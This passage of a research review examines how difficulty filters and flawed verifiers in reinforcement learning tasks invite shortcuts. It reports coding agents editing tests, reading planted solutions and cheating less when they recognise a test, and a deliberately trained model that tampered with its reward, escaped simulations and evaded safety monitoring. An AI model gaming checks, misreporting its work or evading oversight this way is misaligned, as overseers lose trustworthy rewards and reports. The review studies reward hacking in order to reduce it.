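Length is a poor measure of reasoning, because both long and short responses can indicate problems. In tests with DAPO, *Re²* (2026) found that wrong solutions were noticeably longer than correct ones, often because the model kept trying to fix a bad start. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that responses shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO as the model learned to answer without reasoning. When the reward also scored the reasoning but had no length penalty, responses grew uncontrollably without a matching gain in accuracy.

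Nohara and colleagues studied length more systematically by training versions of three models with different length penalties. In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. For one 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, the best version with a length penalty was right 24.7% of the time and wrote about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty was right 19.5% of the time and wrote more than 12,000. Responses cut off during testing didn't explain the decline in accuracy.

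But as responses became longer, the model's most common answer was right on more problems, even though its individual attempts varied more. The most common answer can be right even when most attempts are wrong. For example, if a model attempts a problem 16 times, gets the right answer six times and gives ten different wrong answers, its accuracy is only 37.5%, but its most common answer is right. The extra reasoning therefore seems to be useful, even where it makes a single attempt less reliable.

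*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) also found that some long solutions to AIME problems were productive and others weren't, and that length alone didn't distinguish them. Discarding solutions longer than 12,000 words worked better than having no limit, but much tighter limits sharply reduced accuracy.

Researchers also can't tell from length whether the written reasoning affected the answer, so they measure that separately. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that models' internal activity followed different paths on hard and easy problems, even after correcting for length. The difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones was clearest in competitive programming. Training may therefore change how a model computes its answer in ways that a token count doesn't measure.

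## What happens when tasks are filtered for both difficulty and reliable checking?

No published experiment appears to have compared the two filters separately and together. That would take four training runs with the same model and budget: one without filters, one with each filter alone, and one with both. Researchers would then count how many rewarded rollouts in each run took a shortcut. Helff and colleagues varied only the check, other studies have varied only the difficulty, and the study closest to applying both filters changed several things at once.

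Testing the filters separately could mislead, because the value of one may depend on the other. Suppose a model properly solves easy tasks in 50% of its rollouts and hard ones in 2%. When it doesn't solve a task, it guesses the answer 10% of the time on ordinary tasks and 0.2% of the time on tasks that the developer has screened for guessable answers. The earlier formula, s / (s + (1 − s)g), then gives these values for reward precision:

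| | Not screened | Screened |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 91% | 99.8% |
| Hard tasks | 17% | 91% |

Screening adds 9 points on the easy tasks and 74 on the hard ones, so a developer who tried it only on easy tasks would conclude that it hardly matters. In this example, applying both filters also gives the same precision as applying neither.

### Programs that meet a weak specification

The closest thing to a test of both filters is *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny file contains both code and a formal specification, which defines in logic which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. For a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, the specification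 might require the result to equal n(n + 1)/2. The verifier tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every allowed input, whereas ordinary tests check only a few.

The proof covers only what the specification states. In a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Such a specification is unfaithful, because it doesn't match the task described in words. Other specifications were leaky, meaning that they gave the solution away. One task asked for the remaining area of a farm, but the file already contained a helper function that computed it, and the specification required the result to equal that function's output. A one-line program that called the helper passed. (Calling the helper is a sensible way to solve the task as written. It counts as a shortcut only because the designers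 wanted the model to work out the calculation.)

Tan first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 tasks without screening the specifications. A program earned 1 if it passed the verifier, 0.1 if it compiled but didn't pass, and 0 otherwise. Programs that altered the specification or switched off the verification also earned 0. The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

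Tan then read the model's outputs on five held-out tasks at successive points in training. The programs had become short and repetitive, and several passed by returning a constant or calling a helper. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from shortcuts. A held-out score can miss shortcuts when, as here, the held-out tasks come from the same collection as the training tasks and share their flaws.

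### Training on screened specifications

For the next run, Tan started from a wider collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks and had Claude Opus 4.5 score each one from 0 to 3 on faithfulness, leakage and difficulty. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, and allowed a little leakage. This left 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for testing. The first run's tasks came from APPS, and only 196 of the 677 APPS tasks passed the filter. That suggests the first run included many flawed or trivial tasks that the model could exploit, although Tan reports no human check of the scores.

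| Average reward | Unscreened tasks | Screened tasks |
|---|---|---|
| held-out tasks, before training | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| held-out tasks, best | 0.581 (step 430) | 0.247 (step 120) |
| held-out tasks, final | 0.539 (step 500) | 0.097 (step 150) |
| training tasks, final | 0.752 | 0.090 |

Tan concludes that the screened tasks give a stricter signal, more closely tied to real skill at writing verified programs, and that the model overfitted less. The first conclusion is plausible, since a task that accepts 0 as an answer can't reward much beyond giving that answer. The evidence for less overfitting is weak. The model did about equally well on training and held-out tasks, but only because its reward fell on both, which left it little chance to overfit. On the training tasks, the reward fell from 0.197 to 0.090 over the last 30 steps.

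Because programs earn partial credit for compiling, the decline in the pass rate may be worse than the decline in reward. If every program compiled and none passed the verifier, the average reward would be 0.1, which is close to both final values. A final reward of 0.097 could therefore mean a pass rate anywhere from zero to 9.7%. The thesis's abstract gives 9.7% as the pass rate, but that is the upper limit. By the same arithmetic, between 16% and 25% of programs passed at the peak.

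Tan noticed in the first run that partial credit drew the model towards templates that merely compile. Hard tasks should strengthen this effect, because when no program in a group passes, the ones that compile score highest, and GRPO gives them full-sized advantages even though they earn only 0.1. Screening may have removed one shortcut and led the model to use another. This is only a guess, since Tan doesn't report how many of the final programs compiled, but it fits the numbers.

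The two runs also differed in ways besides the screening. The tasks came from eight sources instead of one, and the model had to return its code in separate fields of a structured format called JSON instead of writing a single program. In a later run with a larger model, about 70% of the early outputs on held-out tasks were invalid JSON, and this fell to 1–2% by the end. Part of the rise from 0.003 to 0.247 may therefore reflect the model learning to produce valid JSON. And because Tan applied the three criteria together, the results don't show the effect of difficulty separately from that of better specifications.

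It also doesn't show whether shortcuts became rarer. Tan defines a "hack rate", the share of passing programs that changed the specification or used a forbidden way around the verifier, but gives no figure for the screened run. That measure would also miss the original problem, because a program that returns 0 for the cowbell task doesn't change the specification.

A model could still learn from the screened tasks. In the later run, a model with 30 billion parameters had up to four attempts at each task and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%, peaking at 32.5%. The model, the reward and the number of attempts had all changed since the earlier run, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. The error messages probably contributed little directly, since 87 of the 90 successes in the logged held-out attempts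 came on the first try.

### Filtering again as the model improves

Tan screened the tasks once, but the flaws that remain can matter more as a model learns. Zyphra filtered its tasks again between the major stages of reinforcement learning for ZAYA1-8B, a small reasoning model. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, the current model attempted the tasks each time, first in its ordinary mode and then reasoning at length under conditions closer to training. Each pass removed the tasks with the highest pass rates. The first stage had already excluded tasks the model solved more than 75% of the time.

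When learning stalled, the developers could usually trace the plateau to one of three causes:

- the tasks had become too easy
- the tasks were effectively impossible within the length limit
- a flaw in the verifier or the data made a shortcut easier than reasoning.

They also observed that a crude verifier is good enough while a model is weak, but that small errors can dominate the learning signal once the model solves nearly everything. Suppose 20 tasks out of 1,000 have a flaw that sometimes rewards a shortcut, and 480 sound tasks also produce a mixture of successes and failures. The flawed tasks then make up 4% of those the model can learn from. If the model masters all but 30 of the sound tasks, the same 20 flawed tasks make up 40%. Dropping mastered tasks raises the flawed share of the remaining pool in the same way, so a verifier accurate enough for the original collection may not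 be accurate enough for the filtered one.

ZAYA1-8B's training algorithm gives rare successes even more weight. It divides by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation, to learn more from hard problems. With 16 rollouts per task, a lone success gets an advantage of 15, compared with about 3.9 under GRPO. A lucky guess gets the same advantage. The group's total positive advantage also grows as tasks get harder, from 8 with eight successes to 15 with one, whereas under GRPO it shrinks.

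The developers gave no reward to highly repetitive responses, even when the final answer was right. They detected repetition by measuring how well each stretch of a response could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses more.

Accuracy on the 2026 AIME problems rose from 68.3% to 89.1% over all of reinforcement learning. The developers didn't test the stages separately, didn't train without the refiltering and didn't count shortcuts. Their list of causes draws on useful practical experience, but they don't report how often each one occurred.

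### Why defective tasks collect among the hard ones

A difficulty filter tends to remove tasks whose checks, like the cowbell specification, accept incorrect solutions, because these tasks look easy. But it tends to keep tasks with wrong answer keys, because they look hard.

Wan and Chen (2026), in *LONGZERO*, saw this in questions that a model wrote for itself. The model first plans a fictional world, with a list of facts, questions and answers, and then expands the facts into eight long documents. A program keeps a question only if its answer appears in the documents. The same model then tries each remaining question up to four times, and the question is used for training only if the model gets it right at least once and wrong at least once.

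| Result of the attempts | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| always right | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| mixed (kept) | 17.7% | 13.1% |
| always wrong | 13.0% | 18.6% |

Wan and Chen inspected the questions that the model always got wrong and found that many were defective. They don't say how many, but defects that are rare overall can be common within such a small group. If 2% of all the questions had wrong answers and the smaller model always failed them, they would make up 15% of its always-wrong questions. If 5% did, they would make up 38%.

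One discarded question was when Enrico Vittori first used a product called Soleil Tincture. The answer key had 1897, but the documents also included his use of it in 1890 and 1896. The model answered 1896 twice and 1890 twice, and the verifier marked all four answers wrong, although 1890 was the best supported by the documents. Checking that the key's answer appeared in the text didn't catch the error, because 1897 did appear.

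Dropping every question that the model never solves removes questions like this one, but Chakma and colleagues found that it also removes sound questions that the model could solve with more tries. A developer who wants to keep the hardest problems therefore has to check those problems' answers another way.

Selecting questions with middling pass rates can also let in faulty answer keys. Another question asked who had founded a railway company. One document named Demetrios Kostas and another named Anastasia Kostas, but the key listed only Demetrios. The model gave each name once, so the question counted as suitably hard and went into the training set, where the verifier penalized the answer Anastasia even though one of the documents supported it.

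The filter favours such ambiguous questions. If a model picks each of two supported answers half the time, its four attempts will include both right and wrong answers 87.5% of the time. A sound question that it solves in 95% of attempts will give a mixed result only about 19% of the time. The ambiguous question is therefore more than four times as likely to reach training, and the model can only guess which answer the key marks as correct.

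The verifier can also reward hedging, because it accepts any final answer that contains the reference answer and is at most 128 characters longer. The limit is intended to stop the model from listing many candidates, but "Demetrios Kostas or Anastasia Kostas" would still pass if either name were the reference answer. Wan and Chen don't report whether the models learned to hedge in this way.

The smaller model's average accuracy on five benchmarks of reasoning over long documents rose from 54.7% to 57.4%, and the larger model's rose from 44.6% to 45.7%. Both gains were slightly larger than those from training on questions built from existing texts. The experiment didn't include a model trained without the difficulty filter, so it doesn't show how the filter affected accuracy, let alone the use of shortcuts.

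### Generating harder tasks with the same exact check

A program that writes tasks can make them harder without making them more likely to be defective. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 such programs by hand and called them verifiable environments. Each one generates new problems at a chosen level of difficulty and checks the answers exactly. In the sorting environment, a higher level means a longer list of numbers to sort. The checker can run a sorting program, while the model has to sort by reasoning.

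Some environments can generate and check problems without a program that solves them. To make a sudoku, the generator fills in a valid grid and hides some of the cells, and the checker only has to apply the rules. To make a calculus problem, the generator can choose a function, give the model its derivative and ask for the original. The answers remain correct at every difficulty level, so a low pass rate can't come from a mistyped answer key, though a bug in the generator or checker could still affect many problems at once.

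Difficulty adapts separately in each environment. Training starts at level 0, and when the model's success rate at the highest current level reaches 90%, the program adds the next level. Once the range reaches a set width, the program drops the lowest level each time it adds a new one. The model therefore works mostly on problems just beyond those it has mastered.

To test whether this helps, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and, separately, on multiplication. They compared adaptive difficulty with three fixed ranges (levels 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100), using the same checker throughout. With levels 0 to 1, the model soon mastered every problem, so every group had zero variance and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were unsuitable and the model learned slowly. Adaptive difficulty maintained the highest share of useful problems. It also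 matched or beat the fixed range of 0 to 20 on test problems drawn from that same range.

The advantage held for four models trained on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the highest level reached ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. No single fixed range could suit them all, and a fixed range of 0 to 20 gave lower accuracy on 50 environments the models had never seen.

These comparisons are good evidence that difficulty matters for accuracy when the check is exact. Zeng and colleagues' main result is weaker evidence because their comparison also changed the tasks. A model that had stopped improving on its original training data gained 3.37 points on six benchmarks after training in all 400 environments. Further training on the original data raised its score by 0.49 points and used over three times as much computing time.

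Shortcuts weren't measured, but some of the environments should discourage guessing because they have many possible answers. A list of five different numbers has 120 possible orders and a list of ten has about 3.6 million, so the chance of guessing the right order falls very quickly as the task gets harder. This is the condition under which harder tasks can keep reward precision high. A task that required only a yes or no answer, such as whether a path exists, would lack this protection at every difficulty level, even with an exact checker.

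Exact checks at this scale also took a lot of work. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models build the environments, but the models struggled to write unambiguous questions, generators that reliably produced valid and varied problems, and checkers that handled the many forms an answer might take. A developer who automates this step to get more tasks may therefore bring the defects back.

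### Searching for the edge of a model's ability

Many generators have no single scale of difficulty. In the arithmetic game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and a problem can become harder through more numbers, larger numbers or a more distant target. Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, treat each combination of settings as a level and search for useful ones during training. They score a problem by its "regret":

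regret = 0 if no rollout succeeds, otherwise 1 − (share of rollouts that succeed)

A level's regret is the average regret of its recent problems. The method trains mostly on levels with high regret, makes small changes to their settings to find new ones, and occasionally tries a level at random. It also raises the priority of levels that the model hasn't trained on recently, in case they have become solvable.

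Faro and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 500 steps with different ways of choosing levels and tested it on settings they had kept out of training. The largest gain came on calculating the exact probability of an outcome when rolling several dice.

| How training chose levels | Accuracy on the dice task |
|---|---|
| new levels at random at every step | 23.4% |
| fixed set of levels, best method of choosing among them | 33.3% |
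| high-regret levels, plus random new ones | 33.5% |
| high-regret levels, plus altered versions of them | 62.5% |
| full method | 71.8% |

The gain came from finding new levels close to those the model could already partly solve. Random new levels did worst, so a larger supply of problems wasn't enough on its own. On four other tasks, the full method beat the best alternative by 4 to 22 points. The largest gain came from another run of 500 steps and the smaller ones from runs of 200, which suggests that a fixed set of levels does the most harm when training is long enough to exhaust it.

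Like the pass rate from which Faro and colleagues calculate it, regret does not distinguish correct guesses from correct reasoning. With eight rollouts per problem, average regret is highest at a pass rate of about 26%. A model that picks at random among four options has a pass rate of 25%, so a level of four-option questions would stay near the top of the list while the model kept guessing. None of the five tasks is multiple choice, and an exact probability is hard to guess. But one task asks for the area of the largest island in a grid, a whole number that is probably easier to guess on small grids.

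Faro and colleagues mention that rule-based rewards help prevent reward hacking, but they measured only accuracy. Testing on newly generated problems makes memorised answers unlikely, but a model could still use a rule of thumb that works on that generator's problems. The five tasks come from ReasoningGym, where Yu and colleagues found that training often made answers depend less on the written reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short in models trained with fixed and adaptive difficulty levels would show whether adapting the difficulty changes this dependence, without requiring new tasks.

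## What do coding agents do when a task is too hard or badly built?

A model that answers a mathematics question can only submit an answer, but a coding agent can run commands, edit files and often read the tests that will grade its work. This difference matters when a task has no honest solution. A model given a mathematics problem with a wrong answer key usually fails, because it earns the reward only if it happens to give the same wrong answer. A coding agent that can see a faulty test can write code to satisfy it, so faulty coding tasks can produce many more false positives.

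### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat in this situation. They took programming puzzles from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and bug fixes in real software projects from SWE-bench, then had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. If the original test expects f(2) to equal 4, the "one-off" version expects 5 and the "conflicting" version expects both. They told agents to follow the instructions over the tests, so any agent that passes must have broken the instructions, and the pass rate is the cheating rate. To check that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, they ran each project's original fix and an empty fix against the altered tests, and dropped the task if either passed.

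GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The SWE-bench tasks are more complex, which might explain the gap, but agents also had more tools there. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to, and others wrote code that worked only for the tested cases.

Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Letting them stop and report a faulty task cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Many of these agents could apparently recognise that a task was faulty, but cheated when they had no other way to finish.

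Newer models still cheat on such tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four models released in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on samples of 100 tasks. All four cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks, but on at most 2% of tasks from another benchmark, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). EvilGenie also uses LiveCodeBench problems and makes cheating easy, but its problems aren't deliberately impossible. The contrast suggests that these models are much less likely to take an easy shortcut when they can solve the task honestly. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

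### Telling agents not to cheat

The wording of the instructions can greatly affect how often a model cheats. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. With the same wording, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

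Developers report similar tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's capabilities and risks. The online digest *Reward Hacking* gives these rates from Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is no longer the newest Claude model.

| Impossible tasks | Instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| coding | no | 45.0% | 37.5% |
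| coding | yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| using a computer's graphical interface | no | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| using a computer's graphical interface | yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row, but it still cheated on a fifth of the coding tasks when given the instruction. Opus 4.6 cheated more on the computer-use tasks with the instruction than without it.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found the same mixture in a larger experiment with 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when given these instructions, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. Without the instructions, agents passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.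 If those passes had been training rewards, about 63% of the rewards would have gone to solutions reached without cheating.

Agents are also more likely to cheat when they see that a teammate's cheating was accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested six leading models and told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when there were no teammates' submissions to read, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. If agents share a record of their work, one exploitable task could therefore affect what they do on other tasks.

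### Do agents cheat more on harder tasks?

Impossible tasks show what agents do when there is no honest way to pass, but most hard tasks have one. Roth and colleagues tested agents on 89 tasks that are done by typing commands in a terminal. They planted a shortcut in each task by putting the reference solution and the grading tests in a folder the agent could open, and software recorded every access. The recorded rate is a lower bound on cheating because the software can't detect other shortcuts.

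The researchers ran each agent with no warning and with four increasingly specific warnings. The table shows how often agents opened the planted files under three of these conditions: no warning, a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, and an explicit ban on reading the folder.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Explicit ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
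| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column probably overstates how often agents cheat deliberately. Roth and colleagues say the folder contained a note with an instruction not to explore it, but the note they print only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The runs with the general warning give a fairer measure and are the most realistic case, since a developer rarely knows in advance which shortcut an agent will find. Gemini's higher rate under that warning could be due to chance, because each figure is based on fewer than 90 runs.

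Under the general warning, agents cheated more on harder tasks. Roth and colleagues measured difficulty by how long the models took to solve a task legitimately: up to 5 minutes for easy tasks, 5 to 15 for medium ones, and longer for hard ones. They also classed a task as hard if no model solved it. Their result is the most direct evidence that cheating rises with difficulty when an honest solution exists, but an agent that works for longer also has more time to come across the folder. Gemini accounts for 46% of the cheating runs under this warning, so the average may mostly reflect one model. The hard group may also include tasks that are impossible for current models.

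The timing of the cheating also suggests that agents don't cheat mainly as a last resort. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run, which suggests that many agents found the files while looking around at the start. (Roth and colleagues give this result for 160 runs, but their table lists only 113 runs with cheating under the general warning.) But difficulty clearly played a part in some cases. In one run with a more specific warning, Claude Opus 5 worked out that its own method would take hours and then looked up the method in the reference solution.

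### How much do cheating rates depend on the test?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that this test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

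GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Each rate is an average over all 25 scenarios, so we can't tell from it whether cheating varies with difficulty. But the rates differ widely between models on the same tasks, so another model may learn to cheat on a task that is safe for training the first.

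A model that rarely cheats on one test may cheat more often on another. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a different benchmark and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although they scored the same on Gray Swan's test. In an environment with a planted shortcut, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With the same line added, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative, but they raise the possibility that some models cheat less when they know they are being tested. If so, tests that models can recognise would underestimate how often those models cheat.

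### What Anthropic found in its training tasks

A training environment for an agent includes the task, the files and tools the agent can use, and the program that assigns the reward. A flaw in any of these can make the reward wrong. Anthropic described such flaws in its own training in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), published after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic says that environments where the agent can cheat, or can't succeed without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior.

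In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to raise its score on a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic restarted training from a version of the model that hadn't yet learned these habits and changed the environments that had led to them.

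By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt both the system that ran them and its review process. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and took them out until they were fixed. Each repaired environment had to pass review again before returning to training.

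That figure covers broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as opportunities to cheat, so it isn't an estimate of how many environments agents could exploit. It also excludes flawed environments that escaped detection. Sometimes automated monitors flagged a real problem but human reviewers dismissed it as a false alarm, which left the environment in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. After the summer's incidents, it also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some stayed paused until people could review them.

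### A model trained on exploitable tasks

Anthropic deliberately trained a model comparable in size to its Opus models on 80 such environments to see whether it would become a reward-seeker. These were real environments that a model had exploited in at least one earlier training run or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behavior in which a model represents its grader and acts according to what it believes the grader will reward.

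The trained model strongly pursued high scores, well beyond the tasks it had practised. Anthropic tested it in simulations where another language model produced the results of every action, so nothing real was at risk. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems, including those of third parties. It would also tamper with its own reward, give advice on building biological weapons when a grader would reward it, and evade safety monitoring to cheat.

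Anthropic ran the security simulations on the same model before this training and on several of its released models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that training on exploitable tasks can cause serious misbehavior elsewhere, which none of the mathematics experiments tested. But it doesn't show how many flawed tasks it takes, because all 80 environments were known to be exploitable, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of its production mix. Comparing the model before and after training also doesn't show how much of the change came from cheating and how much from additional reinforcement learning. Training a second copy of the earlier model on repaired versions of the 80 environments would help separate the two.

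Anthropic reports that adding environments designed to train aligned behavior substantially reduced reward hacking and reward-seeking. It also credits its review of environments with preventing more dangerous behavior in its released models. This second claim is plausible, but the released models differ from the experimental one in many ways besides the quality of their environments.

Corrective training worked less well in an earlier Anthropic study. According to The Decoder, reinforcement learning from human feedback made a reward-hacking model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned when it was programming. The study also found that strict instructions against hacking could make models more likely to sabotage work and lie. Anthropic therefore tried "inoculation prompts", which tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in that setting. The idea is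 that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to ignore what people want. An instruction that reduces cheating in a finished model may therefore do harm during training if the model still finds ways to cheat.

The published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow also include a passage that permits unintended strategies in buggy training environments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was far more likely than any other model to edit this passage when asked about the principles.

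### Telling hard tasks from impossible ones

Dropping never-solved tasks removes most mathematics problems with wrong answer keys, but it can miss impossible tasks on which an agent can cheat. If an agent passes an impossible coding task by cheating in half its rollouts, the task has a pass rate of 50%. Even the 30–70% range that worked best for Bae and colleagues would keep that task, and under GRPO the agent would learn as much from it as from any other, but would learn only to cheat.

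GRPO also penalizes good behavior on such tasks. If one rollout in a group cheats and passes while the rest stop and report that the tests are faulty, GRPO reinforces only the cheating rollout and makes honest reports less likely. A filter that adapts during training may drop the task while the agent is honest, because every rollout fails, but restore it once the agent starts to cheat. A developer could avoid this by rewarding correct reports of faulty tasks, though the agent might then report hard tasks as faulty instead of trying to solve them.

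A safer approach is to check that a task can be solved before measuring how hard it is. Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its models to confirm that every security challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task can't be completed. For a programming task, a developer can run the tests on a known solution, which should pass, and on an empty submission, which should fail. Zhong and colleagues used a check that was partly the reverse of this one to confirm that their tasks were impossible. Someone also has to compare the tests with the written instructions, because a known solution written to fit the tests can pass even when they contradict the instructions.

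A task that passes this check may still be easy to exploit. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 terminal tasks from five benchmarks. Three leading models tried to pass each task without solving it or seeing the verifier's code, and they succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). A language model judged which passes were cheats. People checked the first 49 tasks it flagged and found no mistakes. The 22% measures how many tasks can be exploited by an agent that is trying to cheat, rather than how often agents cheat without encouragement. Exploitability may matter more for a training set, because an agent has thousands of rollouts in which to find a shortcut and is rewarded each time it uses one.

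A mathematics problem mostly requires checking the question, the answer and the program that compares answers. An agent's environment also requires checking files, permissions, network connections and other software. A stronger model may find a flaw that earlier attackers missed, so a developer would have to repeat the audit as the model improves, much as the ZAYA1-8B developers repeated their difficulty filter. Impossible tasks are still useful outside training. Anthropic has since added one to its pre-release tests, a misconfigured security challenge that a model can't solve without doing something it isn't allowed to do.
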